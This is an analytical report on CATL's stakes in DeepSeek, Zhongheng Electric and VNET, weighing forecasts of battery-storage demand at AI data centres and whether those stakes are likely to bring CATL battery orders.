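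陆 also writes that the work report told new AI computing centres to install storage equal to 15 to 20 percent of their capacity. That would be unusually precise for such a document, so the claim needs caution. If the percentage refers to power, a 100-megawatt site would have to install 15 to 20 megawatts of storage. With two-hour batteries, that is 30 to 40 megawatt-hours, at most a tenth of what the site would need to balance its own wind and solar power.

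Wang Gang, who heads a cloud computing association in Inner Mongolia, told Yin that putting batteries and chips on the same campus was not real coordination, and that operators should also coordinate planning, daily operation and contracts. He warned that a data centre with cheap, reliable power still needs customers for its computing. A half-empty data centre has little use for a large battery, so battery makers share some of the risk of an AI slump.

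### Forecasts of demand

Manufacturers worldwide shipped 10 gigawatt-hours (10 million kilowatt-hours) of storage systems for AI data centres in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a research institute that 殷 cites. Some forecasters expect 30 gigawatt-hours for the full year. For 2030, 东方财富网's *众巨头“抢位”AIDC储能赛道* gives an industry forecast of 400 gigawatt-hours, and 酷玩实验室 gives one of more than 300.

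Western researchers have mostly studied the United States. Colthorpe (2026) reports in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* that the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) included on-site storage at American data centres in its outlook for the first time this autumn. The American solar trade association SEIA and the research firm Benchmark publish another forecast. 陆 quotes a third, from the Chinese broker Guosheng.

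The consultancy InfoLink expects AI data centres to account for 24 percent of the world's new storage in 2035, up from 2 percent in 2025, according to Das's *Global energy storage additions to reach 1,500 GWh by 2035* (2026). 中财网's *AIDC配储驱动储能需求井喷 2026产业链迎估值重估* (2026) cites a brokerage forecast that they will account for 48 percent of all large-scale storage as early as 2030. For China, the broker CLSA expects an extra 125 gigawatt-hours of storage over five years, according to 智通财经's *里昂：中国AIDC建设规划惠及储能电池需求* (2026).

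The table lists these forecasts in gigawatt-hours per year. The InfoLink and 中财网 figures come from applying the forecast percentages to the forecast totals, and the CLSA figure is a simple average.

| Forecast | What it counts | Near term | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forecasts in 殷 and 东方财富网 | Shipments worldwide | 30 (2026) | 400 (2030) |
| InfoLink | New storage worldwide | 6 (2025) | 360 (2035) |
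| Brokerage forecast in 中财网 | Large-scale storage worldwide | – | 770 (2030) |
| BNEF | On-site storage, United States | 7.4 (2026) | 8.4 (2027) |
| SEIA and Benchmark | On-site storage, United States | 5 (2026) | 24.4 (2030) |
| Guosheng | Added demand, United States | 10 (2026) | 39 (2028) |
| CLSA | Added demand, China | 25 (five-year average) | – |

The forecasts differ partly because they count different batteries. BNEF leaves out UPS and cabinet batteries, and it counts a solar farm's batteries as ordinary grid storage even when a technology company has contracted for the farm's power. Broader counts can be much larger. In February, Google agreed to buy a single 30-gigawatt-hour system from the American company Form Energy, as much capacity as is expected to be shipped to AI data centres worldwide this year. That system uses iron-air batteries, so a large forecast does not necessarily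 mean large sales for a lithium battery maker.

But differing definitions do not fully explain the gaps between forecasts. BNEF expects American on-site installations to peak in 2027, while SEIA and Benchmark expect annual demand to be about five times this year's level by 2030. InfoLink's total for 2035 is less than half of what the brokerage forecast implies for 2030. Brokers benefit when investors are enthusiastic about the shares they cover, which is a reason to favour the lower figures.

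CLSA equates its 125 gigawatt-hours to a quarter of China's storage demand this year but spreads them over five years, so they would add an average of only about 5 percent of this year's demand annually. If China builds the 78.5 gigawatts of data centres that CITIC expects, 125 gigawatt-hours would give each site about 1.6 hours of storage on average, well above backup needs but far short of four hours.

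### The objection that near-term demand is small

In August, Caixin's *宁德时代拓展新业务 5个月内入股三家AIDC相关公司* (2026) described CATL's purchases in this field as forward-looking investments in a market that had yet to take off. It judged that AI data centres would need relatively little storage in the short term.

The shipment figures support Caixin. Battery makers shipped 461.3 gigawatt-hours for storage of all kinds in the first half of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. AI data centres took 10 gigawatt-hours in the first five months, less than 3 percent of what the industry shipped over a similar period, so storage was growing very quickly without them. pv magazine's *Solar slowing, BNEF asks what's next for the industry* (2026) reports BNEF's estimate that data centres will still make up only 3.6 percent of world electricity demand in 2035.

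Some announced projects may never get built. Earlier in 2026, BNEF had tracked 51.5 gigawatt-hours of on-site storage that data centres had announced, started building or switched on. Only 12.1 gigawatt-hours had a commissioning date, according to Energy-Storage.News' *BloombergNEF forecasts 158GW of global energy storage deployments in 2026*. An S&P analyst estimated in June that local opposition to American data centres could delay or cancel 27 gigawatts of on-site batteries. TrendForce expects power supply to fall 268 gigawatts short of what data centres worldwide will need by 2030, more than half of their total demand. Data centres that never get power will not buy batteries, although battery investors often treat such a shortage as good news.

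Orders have started to arrive, which is the better answer to Caixin. BNEF raised its forecast for American storage by 30 percent in October, and Martucci (2026) reports in *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%* that the large cloud companies' interest had turned into firm orders during the year. Fluence, an American company that assembles storage systems, recently took $1.44 billion of new orders in one quarter, including $850 million from data centres. Bonner (2026) reports in *Data centre buildout uplifting US BESS market outlook, Wood Mackenzie says* that the research firm Wood Mackenzie also found data centres were improving the outlook for every part of the American storage market. All of this evidence is American, so it is a weak guide to how soon Chinese data centres will buy storage that lasts for hours.

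Caixin's point is also about the short term, but CATL may have to hold its first DeepSeek stake until 2031, so AI data centres' battery purchases around 2030 matter more to this explanation than their purchases now. If they buy 30 gigawatt-hours in 2026 and CATL supplies 30 percent of that at 500 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it will earn about 4.5 billion yuan in revenue. If they buy 300 gigawatt-hours in 2030 on the same terms, it will earn 45 billion, still less than the 53.3 billion that its storage business brought in during the first half of 2026.

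## CATL's stakes in data-centre power supply and operation

CATL began buying into the data-centre business before it invested in DeepSeek. On 8 April 2026 it agreed to take a stake in the parent company of Zhongheng Electric, which makes HVDC equipment. On 13 May a fund affiliated with CATL agreed to buy up to 38.1 percent of VNET, which runs data centres. The DeepSeek round closed a month later. Caixin's *CATL Buys Into AI Data-Center Supply Chain* (2026) treats all three deals as a single push into AI infrastructure.

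The DeepSeek investment was announced after the Zhongheng and VNET deals, but CATL paid for its stake in June, before it signed the final Zhongheng contracts in August and before the VNET purchase closed in September. Still, the April and May agreements suggest that CATL would have entered the data-centre market whether or not Liang let it into his funding round.

According to 刘, Zeng Yuqun regards batteries as just one pillar of the new-energy business and says CATL buys companies to gain abilities that it cannot develop quickly enough itself. This reason fits Zhongheng well, since CATL gets closer to a product it needs, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek well, because a small stake without votes gives CATL neither a product nor a team of engineers.

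### Zhongheng Electric

Zhongheng Electric, founded in 2001, sells HVDC systems to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other large data-centre owners. According to 字母榜, it had about 31 percent of China's market for HVDC systems in AI data centres in 2025, the largest share of any supplier.

CATL is buying new shares in Zhongheng Technology Investment, the parent of the listed company Zhongheng Electric, rather than in the listed company itself. Zhu Guoding and Bao Xiaoru previously owned all of the parent. After the deal, CATL will own 49 percent of it, Zhu 35.7 percent and Bao 15.3 percent, according to EnergyTrend's *RMB 4.1 Billion! CATL Takes Stake in Zhongheng Electric* (2026). Zhu keeps control, and CATL will indirectly hold 49 percent of the parent's stake in Zhongheng Electric.

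CATL itself is the buyer and will pay about 4.1 billion yuan, of which 3.51 billion is cash and the rest is about 49 percent of its subsidiary Times Tianyuan, a stake valued at 588 million. Under the April terms, EnergyTrend reported, CATL would have handed over nearly all of Tianyuan, at a value of 1.196 billion. Both versions value the whole subsidiary at 1.2 billion yuan, so under the new terms CATL pays roughly 600 million more in cash and keeps just over half of Tianyuan. Tianyuan would then be close to a joint venture between CATL and Zhongheng's parent.

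The shares are new, so the money goes to the parent company and not to Zhu or Bao. The price implies that the parent is worth about 8.4 billion yuan, including CATL's contribution.

CATL gets more influence from this stake than from its stake in DeepSeek. Elaine Chen writes in *CATL invests in China's Zhongheng Electric as AI demand surges* that the stake gives CATL a direct role in corporate governance. If votes follow shareholdings, CATL's 49 percent of the parent also lets it block any decision there that needs a two-thirds majority. The stake is still too small for CATL to make Zhongheng Electric sell CATL's batteries. Zhongheng Electric told its shareholders in its *Announcement on Controlling Shareholder Signing Strategic Investment Cooperation Framework Agreement* (2026) that neither its controlling shareholder nor the person who controls that shareholder would change.

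CATL and Zhongheng also signed a cooperation agreement covering three fields: computing infrastructure; charging and battery swapping for electric vehicles; and power systems and energy trading. Zhongheng has a separate subsidiary for each of the last two. So although this deal looks the most like a data-centre purchase, it is partly about CATL's older business with cars.

The commercial idea for data centres is to sell Zhongheng's equipment and CATL's batteries as one product. 字母榜 says it is unclear whether this will lead Zhongheng's existing customers to buy from CATL. Alibaba and Tencent are large enough to choose their own batteries.

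Zhongheng Electric's present earnings are too small to explain why CATL bought the stake. In the first nine months of 2026, Zhongheng had a net profit of 81 million yuan on revenue of 1.85 billion, about what CATL takes in on an average day. Its prospects look better. 中财网's *中恒电气HVDC卡位宁德时代 合作落地打开成长空间* (2026) reports that contract liabilities, mostly advance payments from customers, rose 153 percent to 405 million yuan. Inventories also more than doubled, to 1.82 billion. The advance payments are the better sign of a full order book, because inventories can also grow when goods go unsold.

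中财网 cites brokerage research that lists Zhongheng's HVDC products for 240, 336 and 800 volts. According to 字母榜, however, Zhongheng said at its August results meeting that its 800-volt products were still being industrialised, meaning it had designs but had not finished turning them into a mass-produced line. Its 31 percent share comes from a market that has mostly used the lower voltages. That lead helps with customers and installation experience, but rivals can try to overtake Zhongheng during the change to 800 volts.

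### VNET

VNET rents space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. It serves them in more than 30 Chinese cities, and its shares trade on Nasdaq.

Two subsidiaries of a limited partnership called PJ Millennium, not the listed company CATL, bought the VNET stake (VNET, 2026). VNET describes the partnership's general partner, Lochpine BG I, as a "non-controlled and non-consolidated affiliate" of CATL, meaning that CATL neither controls it nor includes it in the group accounts. VNET did not name the investors who supplied the partnership's money.

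CATL earns the profit on any batteries VNET orders from it, but the gain from any rise in VNET's shares goes to the partners in PJ Millennium, so CATL's shareholders benefit from that rise only to the extent that CATL put money into the partnership. The funds that invested in DeepSeek's second round present the same difficulty.

The buyers agreed to pay 1.4486 dollars a share for up to 650.4 million shares, or about 942 million dollars. All of the money went to the seller, Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, and none to VNET. Shandong Hi-Speed had bought the same number of newly issued shares from VNET for 299 million dollars in December 2023 (VNET, 2023), so it more than tripled its money in under three years.

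VNET had expected the sale to close in the fourth quarter, but it announced completion on 21 September, as 每经网's *世纪互联宣布宁德时代关联方战略投资完成交割* (2026) reported. The buyers had a reason to close early because the agreement allowed the seller to sell 195 million of the shares elsewhere unless the buyers insisted on closing that part by 15 September. They acquired the full 38.1 percent.

For this they got a large stake in VNET but little power over it. They must vote some of their shares as VNET's founder, Josh Chen, instructs, for a period that VNET did not specify. They also accepted limits on selling some of the shares and promised to support stable control of the company.

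Bloomberg's *Vnet Founder Is Said to Mull Raising Stake to Ensure Control* (2025) reported that a pact was about to end and that Chen would probably lose effective control as a result. He was asking insurers and private equity firms to help him buy out some or all of Shandong Hi-Speed's stake. An investor that would take those shares and vote with him solved his problem, and the voting promise was probably part of why CATL's affiliate got the deal. CATL has accepted similar terms elsewhere, with Liang keeping control of DeepSeek and Zhu keeping control of Zhongheng's parent after CATL invested.

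Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese companies listed abroad, wrote that the deal gives CATL a captive customer for its storage systems and a place to try out new technology. "Captive" is too strong, because CATL votes as VNET's founder tells it and cannot force him to buy its batteries. The chance to try out technology is a more convincing benefit. As 字母榜 argues, while VNET is still planning a site, the two companies can work out how much storage to install, how to fit it with the power equipment and how to reduce running costs. A working design could then help CATL sell to other operators.

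### The plan for gigawatt sites

VNET and CATL itself signed a cooperation agreement on 18 August. VNET described three layers: gigawatt-scale sites that combine computing with energy supply, smaller distributed networks of the same kind, and a "zero-carbon token ecosystem". VNET did not define the last term, which presumably means selling the output of AI models that run on clean electricity. Wind and solar farms would supply the sites through direct connections, so the sites could need hours of energy storage.

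The agreement is not an order. VNET listed the negotiation of definitive contracts for specific projects among the things that might still go wrong.

Profits from selling batteries to VNET would cover only part of what CATL's affiliated partnership paid for its VNET stake. A one-gigawatt site with four hours of storage would need 4,000 megawatt-hours of batteries. At the earlier estimates of 500 yuan in revenue and 82 yuan in profit per kilowatt-hour, that order would bring CATL 2 billion yuan in revenue and about 330 million in profit. VNET says its total capacity, including sites for which it has only secured land, exceeds 4 gigawatts. If it built all of that with four hours of CATL storage, CATL would make a profit of about 1.3 billion yuan, a fifth of the 6.4 billion the partnership paid. To recover the purchase price, the investors therefore need VNET's shares to hold their value, or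 CATL needs the designs to win business from other operators.

VNET already has experience with very large sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images, estimates that VNET's campus in Ulanqab supplies 221 megawatts to servers and will eventually supply 700. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the probable user but marks this as speculative. The campus is part of a VNET programme to build three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036.

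CATL and VNET have a competitor in Ulanqab. Envision (2026), a Chinese green-technology company, announced in August that it had opened an AI campus there that draws directly on renewable power and is designed to grow beyond 2 gigawatts. CATL and VNET signed an agreement to plan their own campus in the same month.

### VNET's finances

In the second quarter of 2026, VNET's revenue rose 14.2 percent to 2.78 billion yuan, but its gross profit fell 7.8 percent to 505 million yuan, according to the company's second-quarter results. Depreciation caused the fall in profit. Once a new building is in service, VNET must charge part of its cost against profit every quarter, even if most of the servers have yet to arrive. VNET's newer wholesale data centres, which large customers rent in bulk, were only 36.6 percent full at the end of June. Excluding depreciation and share-based pay, gross profit rose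 9.4 percent.

By the end of September, VNET had 1,127 megawatts of wholesale capacity in service. Customers had signed up for 96.3 percent of it but were using only 797 megawatts. They will pay more as they move in, and VNET's competitor GDS puts the average wait at about 12 months, according to Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*. Telecompaper's *Vnet revenues jump nearly 15% in Q3* gives VNET's third-quarter revenue as 2.96 billion yuan. Sean reports that power costs squeezed margins at both companies.

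In the meantime VNET has to borrow, because it plans to spend 10 to 12 billion yuan on construction and equipment in 2026 and its operations generated 218 million yuan in cash in the second quarter. At the end of June it owed 23.4 billion yuan and held 7.2 billion in cash and similar assets. Shandong Hi-Speed's sale brought VNET no money.

This could affect CATL as a supplier. A battery that saves money on power may appeal to a company with squeezed margins, but the company has to pay for it up front. It may also ask to pay late. Sean reports that GDS will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres this year but pay only 8.5 billion of that in cash, leaving its suppliers to wait for the rest. CATL can wait longer for payment than most suppliers, which might help it win orders.

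### The Lingang computing centre

CATL has already helped build one system of the kind it hopes to sell, at SenseTime's Lingang computing centre in Shanghai. The batteries there hold 35.776 megawatt-hours. At 500 yuan per kilowatt-hour, they would have cost about 18 million yuan and earned CATL roughly 3 million yuan in profit, so the project matters mainly as a demonstration.

Its software schedules computing jobs, forecasts electricity prices and decides when to charge the battery. An operator can delay some jobs, such as parts of a training run, until power is cheap. Other jobs have to run when users request them, and the operator can use the battery to power those. If separate programs made these decisions, the delayed jobs and the charging battery might draw power in the same cheap hour and overload the grid connection.

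At the price difference in the earlier example, a battery of this size would save up to 6.5 million yuan a year. Moving the computing itself could save more, but that requires control over the servers' workload, which a battery maker does not have.

Accounts differ on who supplied the software. 字母榜 writes that SenseTime developed the platform itself. 钛媒体 writes that CATL launched it jointly with SenseTime and Damao, a company that builds AI models for energy management, at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. These accounts can both be true, since companies often jointly launch a product that one of them mostly developed. Neither outlet says that CATL wrote the software.

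CATL had invested in Damao the same year through one of its investment platforms. Damao works on matching computing with energy supply, so the stake brings CATL closer to the software that controls how a data centre uses its batteries.

The Lingang case also suggests that CATL may not need shares in an AI developer to work with one. Neither account mentions a CATL stake in SenseTime. CATL seems to have gained its role by contributing batteries and, through Damao, some knowledge of scheduling.

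### Hydropower and sodium-ion batteries

CATL has also invested in power generation. According to 刘, it took a stake in the Danba hydropower station in late 2025, and in July 2026 it invested in a second station, Yagen II, together with the Yalong River hydropower company. The two projects will cost 15.3 billion and 33.4 billion yuan respectively, of which CATL is paying only part. Hydropower complements solar power because it can run at night. But 刘 does not connect either station to a particular data centre, so the investments show CATL's interest in electricity generally and are poor evidence of a plan for AI.

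At the Summer Davos meeting in June 2026, Zeng talked about using sodium-ion batteries in AI data centres and said CATL aimed for more than 100 gigawatt-hours of annual sodium-ion capacity within three to five years, 字母榜 reports. These batteries use sodium in place of lithium, so rising lithium prices affect them less. They hold less energy for their weight, which matters for a battery in a car but hardly matters for one installed beside a building.

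Firm demand for CATL's storage batteries has so far come from outside VNET. CATL (2026) announced in April that it would supply the storage company HyperStrong with 60 gigawatt-hours of sodium-ion batteries over three years, for energy storage in general. That is 15 times the capacity that a one-gigawatt site with four hours of storage would need. CATL has not yet announced a contract with VNET for even one such site.

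### CATL as an "AI power company"

These purchases have led commentators to describe CATL in new terms. Li (2026), in *CATL redraws AI ambitions with DeepSeek, VNET and an energy-first strategy*, places it at the "energy layer" of AI computing. 钛媒体 says CATL is turning itself into an energy infrastructure giant for the AI era. 刘 compares it to Nvidia, which invests in cloud companies and model developers that then need more of its chips. In this comparison, CATL's batteries correspond to Nvidia's chips, and CATL invests in businesses that will use more electricity.

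The description captures CATL's ambitions reasonably well but fits its present business poorly. Storage batteries made up about 25 percent of CATL's third-quarter battery sales by volume. AI data centres took less than 3 percent of the storage batteries the industry shipped earlier this year. If CATL's storage customers resemble the industry's, AI data centres buy less than 1 percent of its batteries.

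CATL also has less reason than Nvidia to finance an AI developer, because it gets far less business from each yuan the developer spends on computing. Chips are the largest cost in an AI data centre, while even four hours of battery storage would add only about 1.5 percent to the cost.

CATL's investments in this area may not follow a detailed plan. By 刘's count, the company directly holds stakes in more than 150 companies, including carmakers and a nuclear fusion start-up. A company that invests so widely would probably have bought something in AI in 2026 anyway. In 字母榜's view, CATL has taken shares in AI businesses while leaving itself room to retreat. The cooperation agreements with Zhongheng and VNET suggest more planning than that, but so far they commit CATL to little.

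### What DeepSeek adds

The table compares the three main deals. The DeepSeek row covers both funding rounds.

| Investment | Price (billion yuan) | Control | Closeness to a purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of Zhongheng Electric's parent | 4.1 | Zhu keeps control; CATL has a role in governance | Close: the equipment needs batteries, and the companies have agreed to cooperate |
| 38.1% of VNET, through an affiliate | 6.4 | Founder directs the votes on certain shares | Fairly close: VNET builds data centres, but project contracts are still to come |
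| 2.83% of DeepSeek, through a subsidiary and funds | 15.0 | None | Distant: no known supply agreement |

The CATL group has put more money into DeepSeek than into the other two combined, although DeepSeek is the furthest from ordering batteries. That allocation would be odd if all three investments were meant to sell batteries.

刘 sees DeepSeek as the end of a chain in which Zhongheng's equipment brings power into the data centre, VNET provides the building that houses the chips, and DeepSeek's models run on them. This is a reasonable description of how AI uses electricity, but for CATL to profit from the combination, the three companies would have to do business with one another.

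VNET's halls are almost fully committed, though customers are slow to fill them. DeepSeek could rent space there, but it wants its own data centre. 钛媒体 found that DeepSeek had advertised in April for someone to manage such a project in Ulanqab, where VNET has its campus. DeepSeek and VNET might one day share a power source or a battery supplier, but there is no evidence of an arrangement between them.

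DeepSeek could be more useful to CATL as an owner that designs its own site, because it will be responsible for both the power supply and the chips that cause sudden swings in demand. At VNET, the landlord installs the power supply and the tenant runs the chips. DeepSeek's engineers know when a training run will pause and restart, so they could help CATL and Zhongheng design batteries and 800-volt equipment around that pattern, which neither of CATL's other two investments makes possible. Zhongheng also needs early customers for this equipment.

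However, it would not require 15 billion yuan, since CATL worked with SenseTime at Lingang on a project worth a tiny fraction of that. The June purchase fits the chain more easily, because it cost 5 billion yuan, about as much as each of the other deals, and could have served as an introduction. CATL had that introduction by October, and the group's further 10 billion yuan did not buy it equipment, a building or any known contract.

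## Whether a stake in DeepSeek brings CATL orders

DeepSeek has no known supply contract with CATL, but it could still become a customer. 象先志 argued on 4 June, the day after Reuters published the list of first-round investors, that a developer that builds its own data centres has to arrange its own power supply. By investing early, it said, CATL gets its equipment among the products DeepSeek would consider buying.

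The prospect of orders can explain CATL's investment only if four things are true. DeepSeek must build data centres instead of renting computing capacity, and it must choose the power equipment itself. It must also favour shareholders as suppliers, since otherwise CATL could win the same orders without a stake. Finally, the orders must be worth enough to justify what CATL paid. The evidence is good for the first condition and weaker for each one after it.

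### DeepSeek's plans for Ulanqab

In April 2026 DeepSeek began advertising jobs in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing. The new staff would manage a data centre from planning through construction to daily operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). 投中网's *梁文锋的500亿，投向一座北方小城* (2026) reports that by June DeepSeek was also looking for data-centre design engineers. These adverts are the firmest evidence that DeepSeek plans a data centre there, because it published them itself.

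The estimate of the site's size comes mostly from unnamed sources. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from late July that DeepSeek wants 1 gigawatt of new capacity in Ulanqab, partly in its own buildings and partly leased from other companies. DeepSeek hopes to have part of this running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. No Chinese company yet operates an AI data centre of that size. One of DeepSeek's adverts also mentions a gigawatt-scale campus, which supports the estimate.

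In September Bloomberg's sources added that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) estimates that the chips alone would cost over 40 billion yuan, at the reported price of more than 250,000 yuan each. They would use only part of the site's capacity, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

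By mid-October nearly 30,000 workers were building 22 computing projects in one of Ulanqab's development zones, but 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026) still described DeepSeek's site as a plan. None of these reports names a supplier of batteries or power equipment. Planned capacity in Ulanqab also tends to far exceed what has been built. By August, companies had signed up to install more than 7 million server racks there but had built only 650,000, according to 虎嗅网, and a shortage of land quotas was delaying some of the rest.

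DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, has built computing centres before. It spent nearly 200 million yuan on its first cluster in 2019 and another billion on a second in 2021, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2022 it kept the second cluster more than 96 percent occupied. But an A100 draws at most 400 watts, so the chips together needed about 4 megawatts before cooling. A gigawatt is 250 times as much. High-Flyer's engineers know how to run chips efficiently, but they didn't learn from either cluster how to supply power on this scale, which is a reason for DeepSeek to want help from a company like CATL.

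DeepSeek has raised roughly enough money to build one 1-gigawatt AI data centre. Chinese brokers put the cost at 160 to 170 billion yuan, 投中网 reports, and DeepSeek's two funding rounds brought in about 156 billion. That money also has to cover research and salaries, so DeepSeek will probably build in stages, and its first battery order would be smaller than the full site requires.

### Renting instead of building

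象先志 points out that Zhipu and MiniMax, two rival Chinese model developers, have mainly rented computing from cloud companies, which handle the power and maintenance. By this account, DeepSeek needs an energy partner, though these rivals did not.

The contrast has weakened since June. Zhipu is now working on a 1-gigawatt project, according to 凤凰网科技, and 赵's *DeepSeek们下一场战争，在这座五线小城悄悄开打* (2026) describes a general move among AI companies from renting data halls to controlling their own. This helps CATL's storage business, but if several developers are going to build, CATL has several possible customers and did not need a stake in DeepSeek.

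DeepSeek rents too, and according to 投中网 it relied on rented computing in the period of its V3 and R1 models. Ulanqab's data bureau already lists DeepSeek among the companies with model-training projects in the city, and 赛格大道's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) infers that it has probably been using other companies' buildings. Renting is also quicker than waiting for DeepSeek's own halls, which are more than a year away. Alibaba's cloud business put up a modular data centre in Ulanqab in 100 days. DeepSeek is therefore likely to lease more of its gigawatt the more urgently it needs computing.

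### Who would choose the batteries

DeepSeek can choose the equipment for buildings it owns, but the landlord usually chooses it for leased ones. Orders for leased buildings might therefore reach CATL through an operator such as VNET, which plans 2 gigawatts of capacity in the same city.

Even for DeepSeek's own data centres, another company might buy the largest batteries. A nearby data centre owned by the Chinese operator Zhongjin Data shows how this could happen. It opened in July 2025 with dedicated lines to 300 megawatts of wind and solar power and 45 megawatts of storage, which it expects to supply about 70 percent of its electricity. Inner Mongolia now wants to extend this approach to whole computing parks by letting new wind, solar and storage projects connect directly to their local distribution networks. In such a park, an energy company could own the batteries and sell DeepSeek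 the electricity. CATL would then have to win the order from the energy company, which would have no reason to favour a DeepSeek shareholder.

CATL would also face competitors that already operate in the area. Envision, whose Ulanqab campus opened in August, can supply a complete system, including generation, storage and the software that manages it. Huawei makes chips, power supplies and storage systems, and could offer DeepSeek all three together.

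The site's reported purpose reduces its need for the fastest-responding batteries. DeepSeek plans to use the Huawei chips for inference, which means running finished models to answer users, and has no present plans to train models on them, according to TechNode. Users send requests at different times, so the load changes more gradually than in training. CATL therefore has fewer chances to test those batteries at the site.

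### The claim of priority supply rights

电动知家 makes the strongest claim about orders, that CATL's stake gives it priority as a supplier, but cites no source. No public document appears to support the claim. Other investors' filings do not mention supply, and neither CATL nor DeepSeek has announced such a right. 电动知家 introduces the claim by comparing DeepSeek with the carmakers CATL has invested in, so it may have assumed that the two kinds of investment work the same way.

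Investors that want orders in return can write them into the deal, as Nvidia and Microsoft did when they invested in the American developer Anthropic. If CATL had obtained a similar promise, it would have had good reason to announce it.

Liang might still favour CATL without a contract. 象先志 argues that he looked for more than cash from each investor, and in CATL's case that was mainly its knowledge of power supply. Favouring a shareholder over a supplier with a similar offer would also cost him little. Four hours of storage for a gigawatt would cost about 2 billion yuan, so paying 5 percent extra would add 100 million yuan to a project costing more than 160 billion.

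Liang has little reason to do more than that. DeepSeek competes on price, and in September it released a model that costs 4 yuan per million tokens of output outside busy hours. CATL has no votes it could use to press for an order. If Liang wanted CATL as an investor because its equipment is good, he would probably have bought the equipment anyway.

Other battery companies sell to AI data centres without buying shares in AI developers. 殷 describes three approaches in the storage industry. HyperStrong is building its own computing centre in Baotou, another city in Inner Mongolia. CATL buys shares in companies along the supply chain. Sungrow, Shoto and most others just sell equipment, and a storage association official told 殷 that orders are most concentrated in equipment sales. Buying shares is therefore unusual, and CATL, as the largest battery maker, should need to do it less than its competitors.

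### What CATL's stakes in carmakers achieved

CATL has bought shares in its customers for years, so its record with carmakers is the best available test of whether a stake brings orders. *DeepSeek's A-list investors tick three boxes* (Hamlin) cites Dealogic figures showing that CATL spent nearly 10 billion dollars on investments over the past decade, hoping to secure raw materials and battery buyers. CATL's 15 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek, about 2.2 billion dollars, equals more than a fifth of that.

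电动知家 counts more than ten carmakers in which CATL has invested, including Seres, Chery and IM Motors. CATL's largest percentage stake is in Avatr, where it invested 770 million yuan in 2021 and became the second-largest shareholder. In July 2026 it paid 300 million yuan for 8.28 percent of Qijing, a new brand from Huawei and the carmaker GAC.

According to Liu, CATL hopes to benefit from joining a carmaker's design work early, as a shareholder can. Early involvement improves its chance of supplying the battery and makes it more expensive for the carmaker to switch suppliers later. This matters to CATL because car models need different cells, packs and cooling, and it has to pay for a production line long before it knows how well a model will sell.

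A stake in a carmaker can pay for itself through battery orders. CATL has recently made a net profit of about 82 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so it would have to sell 9.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries to earn back what it spent on Avatr. That is enough for about 157,000 cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries, which a carmaker might sell in a few years.

Investing in customers can also go badly, because when a carmaker fails, a supplier that owns part of it loses its investment as well as a customer. CATL invested in Hozon, the maker of Neta electric cars, which entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025, and in Aiways, which also failed.

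A proper test would compare CATL's share of battery purchases at carmakers it partly owns with its share at other carmakers, but neither 刘 nor 电动知家 makes that comparison. Li Auto is on neither source's list of CATL's carmaker holdings, yet CATL has made a million battery packs designed specially for it. Large orders from the carmakers that are listed would not prove that the shares had helped, because CATL would naturally invest in companies that already bought from it or were about to.

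In 2023, CATL tried to secure orders by offering selected carmakers a discount contract. Lithium carbonate cost about 400,000 yuan a tonne at the time, but for three years CATL would price part of their batteries as if it cost 200,000 yuan. In return, the carmakers had to buy about 80 percent of their batteries from CATL. A battery takes roughly 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour, so the discount came to about 120 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or 7,200 yuan on a 60-kilowatt-hour battery. CATL could afford this because it owned lithium mines. It did not need shares in the carmakers, and they knew what they had to buy and what they would save. Lithium prices then fell, so the discount lost much of its value.

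Carmakers have tried to depend less on CATL. In 2022 GAC's chairman complained that they were all working for CATL. Since then they have brought in second and third suppliers, developed their own batteries and built factories with partners, which Chinese commentators call "de-CATL-isation". Some of these factories are joint ventures with CATL, so depending less on it has not always meant leaving it. 刘 thinks the lithium offer added to carmakers' resentment because it restricted their choices for three years.

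So far these efforts have not reduced CATL's sales. Its battery factories ran at 94.86 percent of capacity in the first half of 2026, and its share of the world vehicle-battery market rose by 2.2 percentage points to 40.2 percent in the first five months. 刘, who otherwise admires CATL's investments, attributes the high use of its factories to cost, performance, manufacturing quality and delivery rather than to CATL's stakes in a few carmakers.

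Shares are likely to help CATL even less at DeepSeek. A carmaker needs a battery for every car and keeps ordering as long as the model sells, so a supplier chosen early can benefit for years. The owner of a data centre buys large batteries when building or expanding it, and then may not need more for a decade. These batteries are also more standard than car batteries, which makes it easier to change suppliers for the next building.

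### How many batteries would earn back 5 billion yuan

If CATL sells storage at 500 yuan per kilowatt-hour and makes a net profit of 82 yuan on each, it has to sell 61 gigawatt-hours, for 30.5 billion yuan of revenue, to earn back the 5 billion yuan that the group invested in June. Earning back the full 15 billion takes 183 gigawatt-hours, about 18 times what battery makers shipped to AI data centres worldwide in the first five months of 2026.

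The table compares the smaller target with what a 1-gigawatt site might need. Most rows scale up the earlier 100-megawatt example. The Zhongjin row uses an assumed battery duration of four hours and the ratio of storage to load at the company's Ulanqab site. There, 45 megawatts of storage serves an average load of about 138 megawatts if the company's forecasts hold.

| Storage at a 1-gigawatt site | Gigawatt-hours | CATL's profit (million yuan) | Sites needed to earn 5 billion yuan |
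|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and backup only | 0.25 | 20 | 244 |
| Same proportions as Zhongjin | 1.3 | 107 | 47 |
| Two hours at full load | 2 | 164 | 30 |
| Four hours at full load | 4 | 328 | 15 |
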